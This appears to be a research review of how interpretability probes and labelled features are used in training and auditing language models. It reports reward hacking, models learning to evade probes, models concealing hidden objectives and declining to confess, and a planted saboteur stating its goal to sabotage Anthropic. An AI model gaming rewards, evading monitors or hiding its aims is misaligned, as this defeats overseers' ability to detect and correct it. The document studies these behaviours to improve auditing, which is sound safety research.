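The post supports the use of rewards with an example about reward hacking, where a model earns its reward in a way the developers didn't intend, such as passing a coding test without solving the problem. The model writes 32 answers, and an accurate probe flags 16 of them as hacks. If the probe catches 95 per cent of hacks and raises no false alarms, about one of the other 16 answers is a hack it missed. Training therefore reinforces about 15 honest answers for every missed hack, so it should reduce hacking much faster than it makes the probe less accurate.

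That is a reasonable account of the first few steps, but it assumes that a hack the probe misses gets no more reward than an honest answer. If it gets more, as undetected lies did in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, missed hacks will make up a larger share of the answers with every round. The post also concedes that the argument would probably fail against a superintelligence that was trying to get past the probe.

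Results from real training are mixed. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* describes an experiment in which a model solving programming problems had access to the code that graded it. A penalty based on a probe eliminated reward hacking in every run, although the probe was only about 80 per cent accurate. The probe did better than a monitor that had access to the right answer but was set to give the wrong verdict 10 per cent of the time. The researchers also saw signs of evasion in a minority of runs. In other studies in the review, training against probes sometimes produced honest models and sometimes didn't. Results were better when the penalties were heavier and an honest strategy could earn a high reward.

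### Byrnes's separation of beliefs from desires

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz's argument against the straightforward version of training large language models on interpretability. He thinks it would be safe only if researchers understood a model well enough to detect any bad thought. But he thinks a different kind of AI could avoid the problem, and he gives human compassion as an example.

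People feel bad when they believe that a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to certain beliefs. In effect, the brain reads its own internal activity and uses the result in training. Yet people don't generally learn to believe that their suffering friends are fine.

His explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. As a rough model, let the vector $\mathbf{b}$ represent what a person believes about a plan, and let

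$$V = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{b}$$

be how much the person wants to carry it out. Errors in prediction change the beliefs, and rewards change only the weights $\mathbf{w}$. If someone expects a plan to hurt a friend, the reward system can make the plan less attractive, but it can't directly alter the belief that the friend would be hurt. The detector reads the beliefs, so the reward doesn't train the part being read. A language model has no such division, because the same training adjusts all its weights.

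Byrnes corrected part of this on 13 February 2026, after a discussion with Rhys Gould. Suppose the system already has two plans for deceiving someone, one that triggers the detector and one that doesn't. The reward won't create the undetected plan, but if the system happens to try it, the reward will make the system more likely to use it again. A plan that only partly avoids detection could also improve step by step. So the separation removes the direct pressure to corrupt beliefs, but training can still favor existing plans that avoid detection. Byrnes still considers this approach much less obviously doomed than ordinary language model training.

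One commenter suggested a simpler reason for the strength of human compassion: an accurate picture of other people's feelings is useful for many purposes, so a person would lose a lot by distorting it. Byrnes replied that a person can have an accurate picture without it affecting what they want. They may know that someone is angry and feel nothing in response. He also says that human compassion is less reliable than it looks, and doesn't claim that copying it would make a very powerful AI safe.

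Another commenter doubted that the brain works this way for anything as complicated as caring about another person's mental state. Even if it does, developers would have to build the same separation into an AI. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* ranks Byrnes's arrangement first but says it would likely be very hard to combine with how companies now train language models. A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed sending the reward's updates only to the weights responsible for desires, but added that such weights may not exist.

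## Which tests separate a true explanation from a plausible one

Suppose a company says its model is safe because training rewarded a feature labelled "honesty". The label may be wrong, most of the honest behaviour may come from other parts of the model, or the model may have learned to activate the feature without telling the truth. The company's explanation would sound equally plausible in all these cases. Researchers can distinguish between them with several tests, though few studies of labelled features have used more than one or two.

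### Looking where there is nothing to find

The simplest test repeats a procedure on something that can't contain the explanation. If the result looks the same, it never depended on what the model had learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two such tests for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led an image classifier to its answer. For a photograph of a bird, many of these maps neatly trace the bird.

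"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of maps that highlight which parts of a picture influenced a network's output. The first test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back, and redraws the maps. The second shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them. A map that explains what a network learned should change in both cases. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, didn't change at all when the weights became random. Two simpler methods passed both tests. Some of the maps also looked strikingly similar to pictures from an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using any network.

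The shuffled-label control is especially important for an honesty probe. Gemma 2 2B represents each token with 2,304 numbers, so a linear probe on it has 2,304 weights. That is almost always enough to fit 1,000 training answers perfectly, whichever ones the researcher marks as honest, so a perfect score on those answers isn't evidence that the probe detects honesty. The probe has to do well on new answers, and clearly better than a probe trained on shuffled labels.

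*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a related mistake. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found "significant" activity, because it looked in a great many places and didn't correct for that. A developer who searches an SAE for an honesty feature can easily do the same. If 20 features have no effect on honesty, and each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to have one, the chance that at least one will look convincing is

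$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

Random controls have also cast doubt on the usual evidence for SAE features. SAEs trained on random networks can get good label scores, and Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* when they randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, they gave every feature a random direction and let training move it only slightly. Labels predicted the activity of these features with a score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. On a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language people speak there, the randomised SAE scored 0.73 and the normal one 0.72.

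These near-ties are less damaging than they look, because "slightly" allowed quite a lot of learning. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point $\mathbf{r}$, so it could become

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u},$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$ with a given concept. The learned part can raise this to about 0.6, or 30 times as much. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The probing scores barely fell, however, so a feature's success as a detector is still weak evidence that it is one of the model's own concepts.

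For the company's claim, the control is a second training run that rewards a random feature with the same average strength and variation as the honesty feature. This is needed because even a meaningless reward could make a model more honest. GRPO, for example, rescales its rewards, so an extra score dilutes the ordinary reward, and if the ordinary reward favours confident falsehoods, diluting it helps. A developer who compared the honesty run only with a run that had no extra reward would attribute this gain to the feature's honesty label.

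### Writing the prediction down first

Psychologists guard against hindsight by registering their hypotheses and analyses before they collect data. Before switching off an honesty feature, a developer can likewise write down which answers should change, by how much, and which should stay the same. For example, the developer might predict that honest answers will fall by at least 10 points when the user wants to hear something false, and that mathematics scores will move by less than 2 points. Changing only that feature, as Woodward's account of causes requires, then shows whether the prediction was wrong.

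Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated a version of this test for ordinary behaviour. An AI agent looks for something odd in a model's answers, proposes a cause, edits the prompt to remove that cause, and collects 30 new answers. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short function called `randomNum(max, min)`. Its answer gave the range for inputs 10 and 2 as 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. The agent proposed that the names "max" and "min" had caused the error. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers with the original names and in one of 30 with the names "a" and "b".

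Many equally sensible ideas failed. Karvonen and colleagues kept these as examples of false claims, counting a claim as false if the proposed edit changed the behaviour's frequency by 15 percentage points or less. The agent had thought each one worth testing, so these explanations were plausible but wrong. Editing a prompt shows only which input mattered, though, so a developer has to change a feature itself to test a claim about it.

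### The same budget without the labels

A labelled component can pass both kinds of test and still tell us nothing that a simpler method wouldn't. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) point out that many studies of interpretability tools don't check whether questioning the model would have worked as well. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a secret rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. Some copies were trained to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain it at all.

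An AI auditor saw ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly. "Relevance patching" uses gradients to estimate how much each fact influenced a decision.

| Extra information | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
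| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Labelled SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

When the model was truthful, asking it worked best. When it wasn't, relevance patching helped a little and the labelled SAE features didn't help at all. Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason in what each tool's scores depended on. Whether a fact belonged to the secret rule accounted for up to 56 per cent of the variation in the relevance scores, but about 2 per cent or less of the variation in the SAE feature scores. The features mostly showed which facts were present. An honesty feature may likewise show that honesty is relevant to a question without showing what decided the answer.

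They also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let $D$ be the decisions the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. For the best possible auditor,

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

Here $I$ is the information the tool gives about the decision beyond what the auditor already has, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If a tool adds 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10 percentage points. A tool that repeats what the auditor could learn by asking adds no information, however readable its output is.

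Karvonen and colleagues made the same comparison on behaviour that nobody had planted. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change the studied model's behaviour, with or without one of three tools for reading internal activity, including an SAE with labelled features. None of the tools improved Claude's predictions for either of the two models. The written descriptions from one tool nearly always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they stated that one led to the other in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where it did. Claude could read internal activity but not change it, so the study did not test steering.

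A fair test of the honesty reward compares the model trained on it with one trained with the same resources on an ordinary probe or an AI judge's verdicts. If the two models are equally honest, the label gave no advantage in training.

### A check of a different kind

Testing on new questions that resemble the training questions is a weak check, because a shortcut that works on one set will usually work on the other. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method for training models to explain their own answers truthfully. It improved results by 35 percentage points when researchers had planted a hint in the prompt, but by only 2 points on a more general set of questions.

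If an honesty reward was based on answers to factual questions, a developer could check the model's honesty in a different setting, such as whether it admits that its code failed a test or lies in a game that rewards lying. The developer could also use a second detector, built from other examples and kept out of training, since a model can learn to satisfy the detector used to reward it. A useful check is one that a cautious or evasive model would fail despite passing the original test.

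### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team gives a model a secret trait and another team tries to find it. This tests the auditors and their tools together. It also catches cases where researchers find an explanation because they already know what it should be, a mistake that is hard to avoid when they study their own models.

In the best-known example, from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, pleasing the reward models that score AI answers, and then trained it further to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective. The auditors used SAE features alongside several other techniques, such as having the model write the user's next message, so the result doesn't show how much the features contributed. Because human auditors can't repeat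 an audit once they know the answer, *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, gave the same task to AI agents.

AuditBench extends this to 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeds if any guess is right, which is a generous standard but the same one for every tool.

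With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without access to the target model's internals. It had another AI write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text. The five tools that use internal activity helped on only one type of model, which had learned its trait from documents describing it and then learned from examples not to confess. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the same tools lowered the average by nearly 4 points.

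Steering towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate the most, to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models steered this way often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. A developer who saw only the confessions might have concluded that the honesty direction was working.

SAE features did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the model, and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, which pointed it towards AI policy. With two tools that didn't use the model's internals, it succeeded in 15 of 16. In another case, the features correctly pointed to competitive programming, but the agent never worked out that the model was cheating on programming tests.

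A tool's success rate may be low because the models barely show the traits planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set criteria in advance for whether a trait was present. A model had to show its trait on more than half of the relevant prompts, and the confidence interval for the increase over the model it was based on had to lie above 20 percentage points. Of 13 smaller AuditBench models, only 7 qualified.

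Tests of auditing should also include harmless models, because otherwise an auditor who suspects every model will appear to do well. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two harmless models along with three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations with each model, and a human auditor had two hours to judge all five. He got every one right, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss. The agent's own reports identified only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two got lost in summaries of thousands of conversations.

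The audit relied on what the models wrote, without labelled features, and the saboteurs hadn't learned to hide their aims. One wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". The result shows that careful reading catches an open saboteur, but gives little idea of how well auditors would do against a model that conceals its aims.

### How the trait got there

All these audits rely on the assumption that a planted trait is about as easy to find as a natural one. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested part of this assumption in *The Model Organism Lottery*, whose title uses the field's term for a model with a planted behaviour. They gave small models one of three harmless traits: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods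 for each trait and adjusted the training so that nearly all the versions showed the trait about equally often. Using two base models and adding some extra versions, they produced 61 models. They then made 96 more by distillation, which meant training a fresh model on the answers of one that had the trait.

Even among versions that behaved alike, how easy a model was to read depended on how it had been trained. One of the tools was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It averaged 41.1 per cent accuracy on the directly trained models and 16.3 per cent on the distilled ones. When the distilled model's teacher had learned the trait through preference training, accuracy was 5.6 per cent. Among the directly trained models, the hardest to read were often those in which the researchers had worked the trait into the original preference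 data, the method probably closest to how a real fault would arise.

No simple rule predicted which models would be readable, and the ranking of training methods changed with the trait, the base model and the tool. Mixing unrelated text into the training data made traits harder to read in two comparisons and easier in two, and it made no difference in four. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so the large gaps between methods are unlikely to be due to chance. Sparse autoencoders gave so little useful signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. However, the models had only about a billion parameters, and the traits were much simpler than deception.

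The effect on audit results is easy to calculate. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden fault, and an audit finds nothing. If the audit detects 41.1 per cent of faults and never raises a false alarm, the chance that the model has one falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.589}{0.1 \times 0.589 + 0.9} \approx 6.1\%.$$

If the audit detects only 5.6 per cent, the chance falls to 9.5 per cent, and the audit provides almost no reassurance. The oracle's accuracy isn't quite the same as an audit's detection rate, but the example shows how much the result depends on the choice of planted model. A tool's success on one type of planted model, including the 58 that Shone and Dunlap used, is evidence about that type.

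Planting a trait in a model can also make interpretability tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the Pando models had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation and that their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original model's. They retrained 80 of the models on the same secret rules with a gentler method. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into words, tended to improve most in the models that recovered the most general ability. Some of the poor results in Pando may therefore come from damage to the models.

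Developers should plant faults in several ways, make sure the models show them equally strongly, and check that the models otherwise work normally. At least some of the planted faults should come from the same kind of training as the model the developers want to make claims about.

### Choosing a feature by what it does

A developer can avoid some of these problems by ignoring labels at the start. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, did this at OpenAI. They took a model with emergent misalignment, caused by training on false health information. For the same prompts, they collected 35 pairs of answers, one acceptable and one misaligned. They then estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to an answer:

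$$\delta_i = -\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{a}-\bar{\mathbf{a}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction, $\mathbf{a}$ is the model's activity on a token of the prompt, and $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is its average activity over many prompts. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the loss on the answer, and a lower loss means a more probable answer. A feature scores highly only if it is unusually active and its activity makes the answer more likely.

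For instance, a feature that is 5 units above its average, with a gradient of $-0.01$ along its direction, scores 0.05. One that is 2 units above its average, with a gradient of $-0.3$, scores 0.6. Someone looking for the most active feature would pick the wrong one. The score assumes the gradient stays roughly constant, so it can suggest candidates but can't confirm them.

For each feature, Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtracted the score for the acceptable answer from the score for the misaligned one, and they kept the 100 features with the largest differences. They then steered with each feature to suppress misalignment in the bad model and to produce it in a good one, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models, and measured the usual effect of random features. More of the features chosen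 by estimated effect changed the behaviour than of those chosen by activity, and the average change was larger. The same was true in a second case, where a model wrongly endorsed users' beliefs.

One feature ranked first in both cases, but the passages that activated it and its effect on the model suggested different labels. GPT-5 described the passages that activated it most as long political arguments. When the researchers steered with it, the model wrote aggressive and inflammatory text, so they called it the "provocative" feature. An audit that relied on the first description would probably have missed the strongest cause of misalignment they found. "Provocative" is a better label because it describes the feature's effect, but it may not fully explain the misalignment, since GPT-5 may have graded some answers as misaligned partly because they sounded angry.

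To find features for honesty, a developer could collect honest and dishonest answers to the same questions, rank features by their effect, and only then read the labels. The top feature might well have a label that doesn't mention honesty.

### Assessing a model trained to be honest

In the earlier example, a model's share of honest answers rose from 70 to 90 per cent when its developer rewarded an honesty feature. The table shows what more the developer could claim as the model passes each test. All the results are invented.

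| Test | Result | What the developer can now claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% honest on the original test | "The model did well on this test" |
| Controls | 70% honest with no extra reward, 73% with a random feature, 74% with a probe trained on shuffled labels | "Something this feature responds to made the model more honest" |
| Written prediction | Switching the feature off cuts honest answers under pressure by 14 points (predicted: at least 10) and mathematics by 1 (predicted: under 2) | "The finished model's honesty depends partly on this feature" |
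| Unlabelled method at equal cost | 84% honest with an ordinary probe | "This feature was the better choice for training" |
| Different kind of check | The model admits failed code tests 78% of the time, up from 60% | "The improvement isn't limited to factual questions" |
| Blind audit of 20 copies with planted dishonesty and 20 clean ones | Auditors find 13 planted copies with the feature and 8 without it, with one false accusation each time | "Reading this feature helps us catch dishonesty of the kinds we planted" |

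Some failed tests would undermine more of the developer's explanation than others. If the random feature had also produced 90 per cent honest answers, the developer would have no reason to mention honesty features. If switching the feature off had changed nothing, only the claim about the finished model would fail. If the ordinary probe had also reached 90 per cent, the feature could still be a cause, and only the claim that it was worth choosing would fail.

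The tests also help with the rival explanation that the feature represents caution. The good score on the original test had raised the probability of "honesty" only from 50 to 53 per cent. Suppose the developer also predicts that turning the feature up will make answers more accurate without making plain yes-or-no answers rarer. If this result has a probability of 0.8 under "honesty" and 0.2 under "caution", seeing it raises the probability of "honesty" to

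$$\frac{0.53 \times 0.8}{0.53 \times 0.8 + 0.47 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82.$$

Testing one well-chosen prediction separates the two explanations far better than the original test did, but the calculation covers only those two. A feature that responds to signs of being tested might also pass, and the developer would need a test disguised as ordinary use to rule that out.

Even after passing everything, the developer can't say "This model is safe because of its honesty feature." One answer in ten on the original test is still dishonest, and much of the honesty remains when the feature is off. The audit provides a limited kind of insurance. If there was a 10 per cent chance of hidden dishonesty beforehand, and auditors using the feature find nothing, the chance falls to

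$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.35}{0.1 \times 0.35 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 4\%.$$

This holds only if real dishonesty is as easy to find as the planted kind. If real dishonesty is so hard to find that the auditors would flag a dishonest model no more often than a clean one, the chance is still 10 per cent.
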